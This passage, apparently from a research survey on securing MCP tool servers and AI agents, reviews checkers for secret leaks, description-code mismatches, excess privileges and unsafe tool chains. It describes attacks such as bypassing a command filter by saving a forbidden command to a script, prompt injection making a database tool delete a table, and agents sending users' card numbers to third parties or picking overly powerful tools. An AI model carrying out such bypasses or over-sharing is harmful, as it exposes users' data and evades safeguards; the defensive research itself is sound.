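At most 53 servers, 4% of those flagged and 0.5% of all those examined, broke either of the rules about return values and outbound requests. Leaks from a handler's return value to the model, the route most distinctive of MCP, therefore seem much rarer than careless logging, at least in the forms this checker recognises. The checker's rules do not count error messages separately, so the survey does not show how often they leak secrets.

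### Whether the model counts as an outsider

Static analysis can show where data goes, but somebody has to decide who may receive it. Yan and colleagues treat the model as an outside party. They point out that a remote model receives a secret as ordinary text and might repeat it in a later answer or pass it to another service, and that the company running the model might store it.

This rule is sensible for passwords and access tokens. The handler can use a token to log in to the calendar service without passing it to the model, so putting the token in the model's context creates a risk with no benefit. Running the model on the user's computer would reduce that risk but not remove it, because the model could still copy the token into an email.

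With personal information, a checker cannot tell from the source code alone whether returning it to the model is a leak, because that depends on a contract or the user's consent. The calendar agent needs the user's appointments to do its job. If the user has agreed to let the model see them, the return value of `list_events` is not a leak, and a leak occurs only if the details reach Bob. But if a hospital has forbidden its staff to send patient data to an outside company, the same line of code leaks data as soon as it runs.

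Yan and colleagues' definition of a leak is probably too broad, because it includes a server that puts a key for Brave, a search company, into the header of its web requests. They argue that the remote service might expose or misuse the key. But services normally identify their customers by such keys, and if the requests go to Brave, Brave is receiving a key that it issued. In the terms of the flow rule, Brave's clearance includes the key's label. The finding would be serious if the model could redirect the request, as happened with Contentful's tools.

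Whether a logged token counts as a leak also depends on who can read the log. A token in a log on a developer's own laptop may be visible only to someone who could have read the token anyway, but a token in company logs that hundreds of employees can search is a leak. Logging credentials is an unsafe practice in all 1,110 servers that do it, but the number that have exposed a credential to the wrong person could be much smaller.

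### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys found quite different rates. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,899 MCP servers in March 2025, a few months after the protocol appeared, but scanned only the 583 with at least ten stars from GitHub users. SonarQube, a general code checker, flagged 42 of these, or 7.2%. The most common problem was passwords or keys in the project's files.

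SonarQube flagged none of the 61 official servers, which companies maintain for their own products. This is weak evidence that official servers are safe, because general checkers miss many flaws. Several companies' servers, including Google's, later turned out to need repairs.

*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) studied 222 Python servers with more than 100 stars each. It combined the results of the code-analysis tools CodeQL and Joern and, for some servers, a scanner from Cisco. Together, the checkers reported 15,962 weaknesses in 191 of the servers (86%). Of these weaknesses, 30% were missing authorization, where a program does not check whether the caller is allowed to do something, and 15% were missing authentication, where it does not check who the caller is.

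| Survey | Servers scanned | What counts | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 | any SonarQube vulnerability | 7.2% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 | a weakness reported by any of three checkers | 86% |
| Yan and colleagues | 10,655 | private data in code, logs or output | 12.4% |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 | a dangerous path confirmed by hand | 0.6% |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. For example, a calendar server might print its access token to a log and never check who is calling it, but handle its inputs safely. Yan and colleagues' checker would flag the log line, and the checkers in *MCP-in-SoS* would probably flag the missing authentication, while MCP-BiFlow would report no dangerous path. The missing authentication could be disastrous if the server is on the public internet, but harmless if only its owner can reach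 it.

The choice of servers also affects the share that are flagged, because popular projects tend to contain more code, which gives a checker more to report. Combining several checkers raises the share further, because a server counts as flagged if any one of them reports anything.

The largest difference is probably in how much the researchers confirmed. Kumar and colleagues don't estimate how many of their findings are true. They had a language model draft 54 queries for Joern and refined them until they ran without errors and behaved consistently, but such queries can still report harmless code. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce checkers' reports on 100 MCP servers and succeeded with only 27 of Semgrep's 141 reports. However, the servers with findings in *MCP-in-SoS* averaged 84 each, so many of them could still have a real weakness even if most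 findings were false.

The 0.6% from MCP-BiFlow has the opposite problem. It leaves out flaws that the checker missed, results that looked less serious and anything the reviewers could not confirm, so it is best read as a minimum for a few dangerous types of flaw. A better estimate would require experts to search a random sample of servers thoroughly for flaws, whether or not a checker had reported any. Averaging the 0.6% with the 86% would not provide one.

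### What an empty report is worth

A checker that reports no problems may not have examined the tool. Zha and colleagues could not match 10.7% of some 90,000 tools to their handlers, so their checker, SCAN-MCP, skipped them. It also did not examine third-party libraries, so a server that inherited the login flaw in the official Python library could pass such a check. MCP-BiFlow can also miss a handler that the program creates or selects only while running.

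Filtering out false alarms also discards reports of some real flaws. On the 100 servers, SCAN-MCP made 130 reports about single tools, and analysts confirmed 105 of them. Without its filters it made 423, of which they confirmed 141. The filters therefore removed 293 reports, 36 of which described real flaws. That may be acceptable for a survey, but not for someone who wants to rule out leaks in a particular tool.

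MCP-BiFlow's marks follow data as the program copies it, but not the decisions the program makes based on that data. For example, a program might send a fixed message only when an account balance exceeds some threshold. Noninterference forbids this because the message reveals that the balance is above the threshold, but MCP-BiFlow would miss it.

Data-flow analysis can also miss permission mistakes. Hou and colleagues exclude authentication and authorization flaws unless they show up as unsafe data flows. If a handler looks up a record correctly but never checks which customer is asking, the path from the database to the return value looks the same as in a correct tool.

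An empty report is still evidence, and its strength depends on the checker's recall. Suppose a tool has a probability p of containing a certain type of flaw, and a checker finds such flaws with recall r and never raises a false alarm. After an empty report, the probability that the flaw is there is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p).

If one tool in ten has the flaw, an empty report from MCP-BiFlow, which has 94% recall, lowers the probability that the tool has it from 10% to about 0.7%. An empty report from MCPScan, with 34% recall, lowers it only to 6.8%, and one from CodeQL, with 3% recall, hardly changes it. These recall figures come from flaws that were already public, so the real reduction may be smaller. If a checker's rules do not cover a flaw, its recall for that flaw is zero and the probability stays at 10%.

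## Comparing a tool's description and permissions with its code

Suppose the handler of `send_email` copied every message to an analytics service. A taint checker could show that the message reaches the network, but a correct email tool also sends messages over the network. To flag the copying as a problem, a checker needs information about what the tool is supposed to do. It can take this from the tool's description, or it can infer which permissions the tool's task requires and compare them with what the code can do.

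### What the model and the user see

The model cannot see a tool's code, so the description strongly affects which tool it picks. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared servers that did the same job. In 72% of cases, the model picked a server whose description met the paper's quality standard, against a baseline of 20%. This rewards developers for writing good descriptions, but may also reward them for exaggerating.

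The person approving a tool usually knows little more about it than the model does. Users cannot inspect the code of a remote server, and although they could read the code of a local one, they may not realize they need to. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that ordinary users may think they are connecting their agent to Slack when they are running a stranger's program with their own credentials. Many hosts do not show the tool's description by default.

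Tool descriptions are often wrong or missing. Wang and colleagues found wrong explanations of inputs in 3,449 of 10,831 servers. Of the 19,200 tools that Shi and colleagues collected, 2,170 had no description. MCP's Python library can take the description from the comment at the top of a function, so if a developer leaves out the comment, the model may receive only the tool's name and inputs.

### Seven kinds of inconsistency

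Shi and colleagues distinguish what a tool is for from what else it does to its surroundings. Write Φ_claim for the function that the description gives and Φ_act for the function that the code performs. Write Ψ_claim for the effects that the description declares and Ψ_act for the effects that the code has. The description and the code are inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

A tool's described function has to match its code exactly, so a description that covers more than the code does is inconsistent. The code's effects only have to be among the declared ones, so a tool declared as one that may write a temporary file is consistent even if it never writes one.

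A tool for searching files illustrates the seven kinds:

| Kind of inconsistency | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | searches local files by name |
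| Undeclared resource use | "Search local files by name" | indexes the whole disk first |
| Undeclared state change | "Search local files by name" | first lets every account on the machine read and change the folder |
| Undeclared data transfer | "Search local files by name" | also uploads the search term to a remote server |

Undeclared state changes and data transfers matter most for corruption and leaks, and they are easy to miss. In both examples, the user gets the right search results, so a tester who checked only those would pass the tool.

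Shi and colleagues found similar cases in real servers. One tool was supposed to convert a local PDF file to text but uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was supposed to save generated code to a file but also changed the file's permissions. A third, meant only to repeat a message, added a secret key from the server's settings to its reply.

A tool can also be dangerous if its description includes features that the code lacks. One trading tool's description said that the user would have to approve each order, but the code submitted orders immediately. A user who relied on that description might have let the agent call the tool freely.

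### How DCIChecker compares a description with code

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to find such cases in Python servers. For each tool, it first gathers the handler code, the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and a list of sensitive operations such as network requests. The list includes any fixed arguments to these operations, such as a web address.

DCIChecker then gives the description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two separate prompts. The direct prompt asks whether the description matches the code, and the reverse prompt asks whether it does not. The model must give reasons for each answer and name the kind of inconsistency, if any. If the answers agree, DCIChecker accepts them. If they conflict, a third prompt asks the model to read the code again, weigh both sets of reasons and decide.

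Asking twice may seem redundant, but models tend to go along with the way a question is put. The researchers measured this on 400 real tools that they had checked by hand:

| Prompts used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Reverse only | 78.80% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.00% | 97.46% |

A model missed more than half of the inconsistencies when asked to confirm a match. It missed none when asked to find a mismatch, but about one in five of the mismatches it then reported was false. The two answers differed on 153 of the 400 tools, and the third prompt decided those cases.

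The recall of 97.46% is probably too high for the whole collection. The test sample contained 200 tools that DCIChecker had labeled consistent and 200 that it had labeled inconsistent. Five labels in the first group and eight in the second were wrong. In the whole collection, however, DCIChecker labeled 15,123 tools consistent and only 1,907 inconsistent. If the error rates there are the same (2.5% and 4%), it missed about 380 inconsistent tools and correctly found about 1,830, a recall of roughly 83%. This estimate rests on only five missed tools, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

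A similar checker did less well on agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested the checker on 633 skills. It reached 87% precision and 89% recall in deciding whether a skill was inconsistent, but only 68% precision and 58% recall in locating the inconsistencies. A reviewer who looked only at the places it flagged would miss many of them.

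DCIChecker also does not analyze the code of outside libraries. It follows calls only three deep, and at that depth 43% of the remaining calls lead to such libraries, while fewer than 5% lead to more of the project's own code. The limit is therefore reasonable for the developer's own code, but DCIChecker could miss a library that quietly reports usage data.

### How many tools have undeclared effects

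The 1,907 inconsistent tools make up 9.93% of all the tools collected, or 11.2% of those with a description. At least one was found in 775 servers (35%), and 183 of these servers contained 60% of the inconsistent tools. Shi and colleagues suggest that tools in the same server often share a template or a developer's habits, and so have the same mistakes.

Overclaiming accounted for 35.4% of the inconsistencies, and the four kinds of mismatched function made up 75.2%. The other 24.8% were undeclared effects, which comprise state changes, data transfers and heavy resource use. These affected about 470 of the 19,200 tools, or 2.5%, which is a better starting point than the overall inconsistency rate of 9.93% for estimating how many tools do something harmful without the user's knowledge.

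The real number could still be lower, since the 470 include tools that merely use a lot of disk space, or higher, since the researchers counted each tool only under its main inconsistency. For example, the PDF converter overclaims because it does not work locally, but it also transfers data, so it may be among the 75.2%. The same is true of a file search that also queries cloud storage, since it has to send the search term there.

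### Accurate descriptions of unsafe tools

A developer could fix the inconsistency in `send_email` by adding "Also sends a copy of each message to our analytics service" to its description. DCIChecker would then report nothing, but the copying would be just as harmful to a user who never reads the description. *SkillPrivus* (2026), a study of privacy in agent skills, also points out that an accurately described practice can still violate the norms that apply to the information.

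Descriptions are also usually too vague to determine what a tool may access. Anthropic's `git_add`, for example, accepted files from outside the project while still doing what its description said. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a description can say a tool selects local files without saying which folders are allowed. Checking the tool's file access therefore requires a separate statement of what it needs.

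### Inferring what a tool can do

Permission analysis begins with a search of the tool's code for functions that run commands, read or write files, or use the network. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a search of 2,562 MCP servers. It found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions such as those that start other programs in 1,237 (48%), and file functions in 613 (24%).

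An email tool has to use the network, so these functions are not flaws in themselves. But a local server normally runs with all of the user's permissions. If an attacker takes over a server whose code only ever contacts a weather service, the attacker can still read the user's private files. Knowing which permissions the code needs makes it possible to remove the others.

The program mcp-sec-audit, which Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, presented, turns the inventory into advice. It works as follows:

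1. It searches Python code and tool descriptions for telltale patterns. For example, `subprocess.run` indicates that a tool runs commands, and opening a file in write mode indicates that it writes files.
2. If the user wishes, it also runs the server in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network. It sends the tools test inputs, including malicious ones, and records which files, commands and connections they use.
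3. It combines the findings into a risk score.
4. It recommends a limit for each capability.

For a finance tool that reads local reports, it would recommend giving the container access only to the folder with the reports, preferably read-only. For a tool that runs commands, it would recommend preventing the program from gaining further privileges.

The pattern search detected something in only 367 (74.7%) of 491 samples from MCPTox, a collection of attacks that use misleading tool descriptions. The paper also reports a 100% detection rate where indicators of a capability are present, but this is nearly true by definition, because the program searches for those indicators.

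In a second test, on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the pattern search flagged both Python servers and none of the seven in JavaScript, a language it does not yet support. The test that ran the servers flagged all nine, but it gave five of them the same risk score, 60.7, although their weaknesses ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The score probably reflects something that all five did when they ran, not their particular weaknesses. No safe servers were tested, so the results do not show whether one would also have scored 60.7.

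Huang, Huang and Milani Fard acknowledge that their recommendations are generic. For example, "Mount only required directories" is good advice, but someone still has to decide which directories a tool requires.

### Deriving file limits for a single tool

Huang, Tang and colleagues try to answer that question automatically. Their program, MCP-FSD, reads a tool's launch settings, input format, description and code. A language model drafts a list of the folders the tool should be able to read or write, and the program adds any others that the code needs to run. The resulting list lets `git_add` read and write in the user's workspace, read the software libraries it depends on, and access nothing else.

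They write Reach(t) for all the file accesses that an attacker could cause by influencing the inputs of tool t. B(t; d) stands for the accesses that are justified by the tool's description and the way it is set up, d. The tool has excess access if

Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d).

The same code can be acceptable in one setup and excessive in another. A general file reader may open any file if the user has set it up to do so, but a tool that works on a single project should not open files outside that project.

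The researchers confirmed 150 cases of excess access by running the tools. In each case, an attack made the tool exceed its inferred limits when it ran without a sandbox, which is software that enforces such limits. The same attack failed when the tool ran in a sandbox, and the tool still did its normal job. This is good evidence that the limits are workable.

Whether the limits are correct is less certain, because Huang, Tang and colleagues did not measure how often MCP-FSD infers the right ones. Wrong limits would make legitimate access look like a flaw if they are too tight, or hide a real flaw if they are too loose. The program also widens the limits to fit what the code needs, so a malicious developer might gain access to a private file by making the code appear to depend on it. The method is better suited to finding mistakes by honest developers, which was the researchers' aim.

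They also report, as a cruder measure, that 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4%) could work with files although file handling was not among their main purposes. Many of these servers probably just save their own settings or notes, so the figure can help choose which servers to examine but is not a count of violations.

### Database accounts with too much power

Excess permissions are easier to measure for databases, because database accounts have explicit privileges. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers that work with databases. It sorted privileges into three levels: reading data, changing data, and administration, which includes deleting whole tables. For each server, it compared the level requested in the setup instructions with the level required by the operations in the code.

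The instructions for 207 servers (81.5%) called for more access than the code appeared to need. For 47 servers, they called for complete control of the database, though the code for 31 of those could only read data or add rows. The instructions for one server recommended an administrator account, though the server only reads three tables.

Some of the 207 may have had a good reason for their extra privileges. The comparison covers only operations visible in the code, and a tool that runs whatever query the model writes may need privileges that its code does not show. But a server that only reads and adds rows doesn't seem to need permission to delete tables.

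Ma and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a reporting server that was supposed to read data but had an administrator's credentials. Malicious text in the model's context caused the server to delete a table of names and email addresses. The command worked because the account had permission to delete tables, and it would have failed with a read-only account.

### The official GitHub server

A server can also give an agent more tools than its task requires. GitHub's official MCP server had more than 90 tools when Errico and colleagues described it in 2025. An agent that only needed to read proposed code changes could also receive `delete_file` and a tool for deleting the logs of automated jobs.

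GitHub (2025) gave the example of a user who needed one tool for reading files and another for reading proposed changes, but had to load two groups with a total of 27 tools. GitHub then let users select tools individually.

Most users never changed the settings. In the talk *Scaling GitHub for your Agents*, Morrow (2026), who heads the server's development, reported that only about 17% of users turned on the read-only mode. Morrow also said that the number of tools had peaked at over 100 and that GitHub had since cut the default to about 40. GitHub made the cut mainly because so many descriptions crowded the model's context and made agents less effective, but it presumably improved security more than the optional settings had.

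Unnecessary tools matter more because models do not seem to reliably choose the least powerful tool that can do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of the 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

The number of tools is only a rough measure of excess permissions, though. A single tool that accepts any database query may let an agent do more than dozens of narrow tools would. Errico and colleagues mention that the official server of Snowflake, a database company, has such a tool. They recommend tools for specific questions, such as one that takes a month and a year and returns the revenue.

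Access tokens provide a second limit. In January 2026, the GitHub server began hiding tools that a user's token does not permit, but only for the older "classic" tokens, according to GitHub (2026). The permissions of these tokens are broad. The server's documentation lists the same permission, `repo`, for reading the logs of automated jobs and for starting them (GitHub, 2026). A user who wants an agent only to read the logs also has to take the job-starting tool off the list or use a token with narrower permissions.

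### Declared permissions that restrict nothing

Developers could declare the permissions themselves, so checkers would not have to infer them. The accuracy of such declarations seems to depend on whether anything enforces them. Android blocks an app from using permissions it has not requested, and studies found that developers tended to request too many.

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, found the opposite in agent skills. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, which spares the user some confirmation prompts but does not stop the skill from using other tools. Of 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those declared less than their contents could do. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement: an Android app stops working if it has too few permissions, but a skill still works if its list is incomplete.

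### What permissions leave open

A permission determines which systems a tool may access, but not which data it may send to them. A read-only database account may still be able to read employees' salaries, and an email tool with access to a mail service can send anything to anyone.

In the postmark-mcp theft, the hidden copies of emails went out through the same mail service as the originals. The package needed network access both before and after the malicious change, so a list of its capabilities would have been the same for both versions. Comparing the description with the code would have been more likely to expose the theft, because the description did not mention a hidden recipient.

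The calendar agent would pass both kinds of check, since each of its tools matches its description and needs the permissions it has.

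## Analysing tools in combination

Each of the calendar agent's tools passes its own checks, but the agent still leaks data because data goes from `list_events` to `send_email`. A checker that examines one tool at a time cannot detect this flow between tools.

### Links that appear in no source file

A taint checker can follow data between the functions of an ordinary program through the calls written in its code. An agent's tools have no such calls between them, because the model chooses their order and inputs at run time. Tools can also pass data to each other through a file, a database or an open browser page.

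Zha and colleagues illustrate the problem using an MCP server with two tools. `write_file` saves text to a file. `execute_command` runs system commands but refuses any that contain forbidden words, such as the command for deleting files. An attacker who can steer the agent gets around this by having it save the forbidden command in a script with `write_file` and then run the script with `execute_command`. The second call contains no forbidden word, so the check lets it through.

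One could blame `execute_command` alone, since a list of forbidden words is a weak safeguard and a good taint checker might well flag it. Another of their cases is harder to blame on a single tool. A server for controlling a web browser had tools for opening a page, clicking on it and uploading a file. If the agent opened an attacker's website and clicked a button that asked for a file, the upload tool could send the site a private file from the user's computer. Uploading files to websites is that tool's purpose. The vendor first considered the report out of scope, but about two weeks later it changed how the tool handles file paths.

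### Secure parts can form an insecure whole

Requiring each tool to meet a stricter standard, such as noninterference, does not necessarily solve the problem. McCullough showed in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) that systems can each satisfy some versions of noninterference and still leak when connected.

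*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, describes two such systems, A and B. Each counts the secret messages it receives and sends, then publishes whether the count is odd or even after a public stop signal. Neither system on its own reveals anything about its secret inputs. Each may send any number of secret messages, so its count can be odd or even whatever secret inputs it received.

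Now connect them, so that every secret message A sends goes to B and every secret message B sends goes to A. Both systems count each of these messages. Write a and b for the numbers of secret inputs that A and B receive from outside, and m for the number of messages between them. A's count is a + m and B's is b + m, and together they make

(a + m) + (b + m) = a + b + 2m.

Since 2m is even, one system publishes "odd" and the other "even" exactly when a + b is odd. An observer who sees different answers therefore knows that somebody entered a secret input. The messages that hid the secret in each system cancel out when the observer compares the two answers.

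Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference for deterministic systems, in which the inputs completely determine the outputs, and joining such systems preserves it. McCullough extended noninterference to systems that can respond to the same input in different ways, as Zakinthinos and Lee explain in *A General Theory of Security Properties* (1997). In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994), McLean found that joining systems preserves this extended version when data only flows from one system to the next, but not generally when the second also sends data back to the first. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that joining systems without such feedback preserves noninterference.

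An agent's tools are hard to analyse in combination because its model's replies vary and data passes back and forth between the model and the tools. Proofs about individual tools therefore cannot simply be combined into a proof about the whole agent.

*On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) lists several stronger properties that hold for a combined system whenever they hold for its parts, however the parts are joined. One is McCullough's restrictiveness, which requires, among other things, that a secret input followed immediately by a public one have the same effect on public outputs as the public input alone. System B fails this test because a secret input just before the stop signal changes the count and leaves no time for another message to hide the change. Existing software often checks for a weaker property. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*,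 by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, shows that the version of noninterference enforced by practical tools such as Jif and JSFlow can fail when two secure programs run in parallel.

The calendar leak has a simpler cause. The model itself violates noninterference, so the agent is not a combination of secure parts. McCullough's result matters more to someone who has dealt with the model's violation and hopes to secure the whole agent by proving each tool secure.

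### Counting and drawing the combinations

A fixed tool set makes the search finite. A set of n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The order matters because a tool that reads private data can feed one that publishes, while the reverse is usually harmless. The calendar agent's three tools form only 6 pairs. A set of 90 tools, about the size of GitHub's official server before GitHub cut it back, has 8,010 pairs, 704,880 sequences of three different tools and about 61 million of four. Adding a 91st tool creates 180 new pairs, so approving it involves checking those pairs as well as reading its code.

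A graph makes the search manageable. Each tool is a point, and an arrow from one tool to another means that the first can supply data to the second. Suppose a customer service agent has four tools: `read_records` reads private customer records, `publish_post` posts to a public website, and `save_note` and `read_note` store and retrieve the agent's notes. A reviewer might draw these arrows:

| From | To | How the data gets there |
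|---|---|---|
| `read_records` | `publish_post` | the model copies it |
| `read_records` | `save_note` | the model copies it |
| `save_note` | `read_note` | through the stored note |
| `read_note` | `publish_post` | the model copies it |

Data can get from the private records to the public website by two routes. The agent can read the records and publish them directly, as an agent with tools for reading private data and for publishing once did with data from a private code repository. It could also save a customer's details in a note on Monday and publish them on Friday, in a conversation where it never opened the records. A rule that forbids publishing in any conversation that has used `read_records` would block the direct route but not this one. Both routes end at `publish_post`, so removing that tool, or checking everything that goes into it, would deal with both.

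It is hard to decide which tools to connect in a graph of how data can flow between them. A model can copy anything it has read into any text it writes, so a cautious reviewer would draw an arrow from every tool that returns text to every tool that accepts it. If that graph has no route from private data to the public, that is strong evidence that the tools cannot leak the data in combination. But for most useful agents the graph will have many such routes, and the reviewer learns little from the warnings. Automated checkers therefore usually draw only the arrows that seem plausible, which shortens their reports but may miss a route that the model could take.

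### How SCAN-MCP searches for unsafe chains

SCAN-MCP, the checker by Zha and colleagues, looks for tool chains, sequences of calls where one tool uses what another returned or changed. It first matches each tool to its handler and collects the code from the same project that the handler uses. A language model then summarises what the tool does and lists its sources and sinks, citing code as evidence. For `write_file`, the summary would list the caller's text as a source and writing a file as a sink.

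SCAN-MCP next asks a language model, for every ordered pair of tools on the server, whether the first tool's output or side effects could supply data to the second, and whether the first could create a condition that the second needs. If either answer is yes, SCAN-MCP draws an arrow from the first tool to the second. For example, it draws an arrow from `write_file` to `execute_command` because `execute_command` can run a file that `write_file` wrote.

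Ordinary code then follows the arrows and applies fixed filters. It keeps a chain only if

- the first tool has a source of untrusted input,
- the last tool has a sink that can affect the server or expose data to the network,
- data passes along at least one of the arrows, and
- the chain contains no more than four tools and does not repeat any.

For each remaining chain, a language model drafts the calls an attacker might make and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file with a certain name. SCAN-MCP counts this draft as a report before anyone runs the calls. Analysts then ran the calls from selected reports in a virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer, and confirmed a report only if the predicted effect occurred.

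Checking pairs of tools takes little time or money. On a server with 22 tools, each pair took 0.44 seconds and cost about $0.0004. At that rate, checking the 8,010 pairs of a 90-tool server would take about an hour and cost roughly $3. Longer chains are harder to check exhaustively because their number grows much faster as tools are added. This is a good practical reason to stop at chains of four tools, but an attacker might use longer ones.

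### What the 27,123 reports show

Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. They then drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by programming language and by where they had found the server, and tried to reproduce every report on it:

| Kind of report | Reports on all servers | Reports on the 100 servers | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 18,701 | 130 | 105 |
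| Tool chain | 8,422 | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 27,123 | 150 | 124 |

Some of the 26 unconfirmed reports may be true, because the analysts could not always get the logins or storage services that a server needed. They also tested three checkers that examine tools individually, and these reported no chains. A language model that only read the projects' code reported eight chains. The analysts confirmed six of these, all of which SCAN-MCP had also found.

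A successful attack does not prove that the chain was necessary, since the last tool might have done the same damage alone. To test this for all 19 confirmed chains, the researchers restored the starting conditions, gave the attacker the same permissions and called only the last tool, with normal, repeated and encoded inputs. The predicted effect never occurred. This is good evidence that the earlier calls mattered, although a cleverer input to the last tool might still have worked, such as one that got past the forbidden words of `execute_command` without writing a script.

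Applying the confirmation rate of 95% to all 8,422 chain reports would not give a reliable count of flaws. The rate comes from a sample of only 20 reports, so even if they were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of all chain reports but none of the 20 in the sample. Several reports may also describe the same flaw. Combining those with the same version of the code, the same last tool and the same type of problem reduces the 8,422 to 6,848.

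The 19 confirmed chains came from nine of the 100 servers. This suggests that about 9% of servers like these had a chain that an attacker could exploit, with a plausible range of 5% to 16%. The number of reports would not give this share, because one server can produce many reports. The researchers collected the servers between April and July 2025, so the share may have changed since then.

The 9% is probably too low for that period, because SCAN-MCP's filters for code evidence and known dangerous operations discard some real chains, just as they discard some real single-tool flaws. Without the filters, SCAN-MCP reported 96 chains on the same 100 servers, and the analysts confirmed 27, eight more than with the filters. Nobody searched the servers for chains that both versions missed.

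SCAN-MCP also examines only one server at a time. It would not check the calendar agent's route, because `list_events` and `send_email` are on different servers, or the attack that combined the MCP project's git and filesystem servers. When a user connects several servers, scanning each one separately does not cover pairs of tools from different servers.

### When an agent sends more than the task needs

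*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies leaks that happen without an attacker. In its main example, a user asks an agent to take the payment date and amount from a transaction record and send them to an outside auditor. The tool for reading files returns the whole record, and the agent sends the auditor the credit card number and security code along with the data the user asked it to send.

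They call this data over-exposure and define it with four sets. D_total is everything the reading tool returned, and D_trans is the part of it that the agent sent to the third party. D_int is what the user explicitly asked to send, and D_nec is what the task cannot do without, even though the user did not mention it. The excess is

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total,

where the backslash means "except for". In the example, D_int contains the date and the amount, and D_nec is empty. The agent sent those two fields plus the card number and the code, so D_OE contains the card number and the code.

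AgentRaft, their program, finds such cases by running the agent. Like SCAN-MCP, it starts with a graph. It compares the type of data each tool returns with the type each other tool accepts, and a language model discards combinations whose types match but which make no sense. AgentRaft then lists the routes from a tool that reads the user's data to one that sends data to a third party. For each route, it writes five requests that a user might plausibly make, each naming the fields to send, so that D_int is fixed before the test begins.

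AgentRaft records each tool's inputs and outputs while the agent carries out a request. A language model matches the outgoing data with the original record, so that reworded fields are also detected. For each extra field, three other language models then decide by majority vote whether the agent could have fulfilled the request without sending it.

Voting reduced errors considerably in a test with 100 office requests. GPT-4.1, the best of the three models on its own, missed 22 of 168 excess fields and wrongly flagged eight necessary ones. The three models voting together missed three and wrongly flagged four. But voting can't settle some borderline cases. For example, an auditor might reasonably need the customer's name to make sense of a payment, and whether the request included it depends on what the user meant.

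Lin and colleagues first tested four agents they had built with simulated versions of popular tools. AgentRaft reported excessive transfers on 319 of 474 routes, and the researchers confirmed 295 of these by hand. So at least 62% of the routes leaked data in one or more of the five attempts. The graph lacked 67 of the 720 links that the researchers found by hand, so AgentRaft probably never tested some routes.

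They then gave the same tools to five existing agents, all running the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. AgentRaft found excessive transfers in 759 of the 2,337 tests in which the agent took the intended route (32%). The rates for single requests varied considerably:

| Agent | Share of requests with an excessive transfer |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.7% |
| Hermes | 23.4% |
| OpenClaw | 30.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 32.2% |
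| Codex | 33.6% |

Because the model and the tools were the same, the differences must come mainly from the software around the model, such as its standing instructions and how much of a tool's result it keeps. Developers can therefore reduce such leaks without a better model. The products may rank differently in normal use, since Claude Code and Codex, for example, usually run their own makers' models.

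AgentRaft designed its requests to lead agents along risky routes, the researchers stocked the files with private details, and a route counted as leaking if an agent leaked even once in five attempts. The 32% is therefore not the rate at which agents leak in everyday use. The researchers do not report checking all 759 cases by hand, but if AgentRaft was as precise here as in the first experiment, about 700 are real leaks. In the runs where agents leaked, 80% of the fields they transferred should have been left out.

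### Unsafe paths and excessive transfers

SCAN-MCP and AgentRaft both draw graphs of tools, but they look for different failures:

| | Unsafe path | Excessive transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Example | saving a forbidden command and then running it | sending an auditor the card number |
| Cause | the tools permit a harmful sequence of calls | the model passes on too much along a useful route |
| Attacker | yes | not needed |
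| What a checker must know | what the tools can do | also what the user asked for |
| Typical repair | change, restrict or remove a tool | return fewer fields, or check what leaves |

The calendar leak is an excessive transfer. The agent needs the route from the calendar to email, so reporting that the route exists would not help its developer much. AgentRaft's definition puts the new meeting time in D_int and the medical details in D_OE. Hiding the details of unrelated events from the model, much as Doshi and colleagues suggest, would prevent the leak without removing the route.

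The two failures can also occur together. An attacker could use a prompt injection to make the agent include the card number, which would then reach the auditor by the same route. Returning fewer fields would still help, because the model cannot forward a number it has not received.

If a graph contains every link that the model could use, model checking can search it exhaustively, and if it finds no forbidden route, no future request can take one. AgentRaft's tests cover only the requests it tried. If an agent leaks on a given route in 10% of runs, the chance that five independent runs are all clean is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so AgentRaft would more often than not find nothing wrong with that route. More runs would make a missed leak less likely, but a developer who must prevent every such leak needs to block it at run time.

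## Testing running tools and detecting changes after approval

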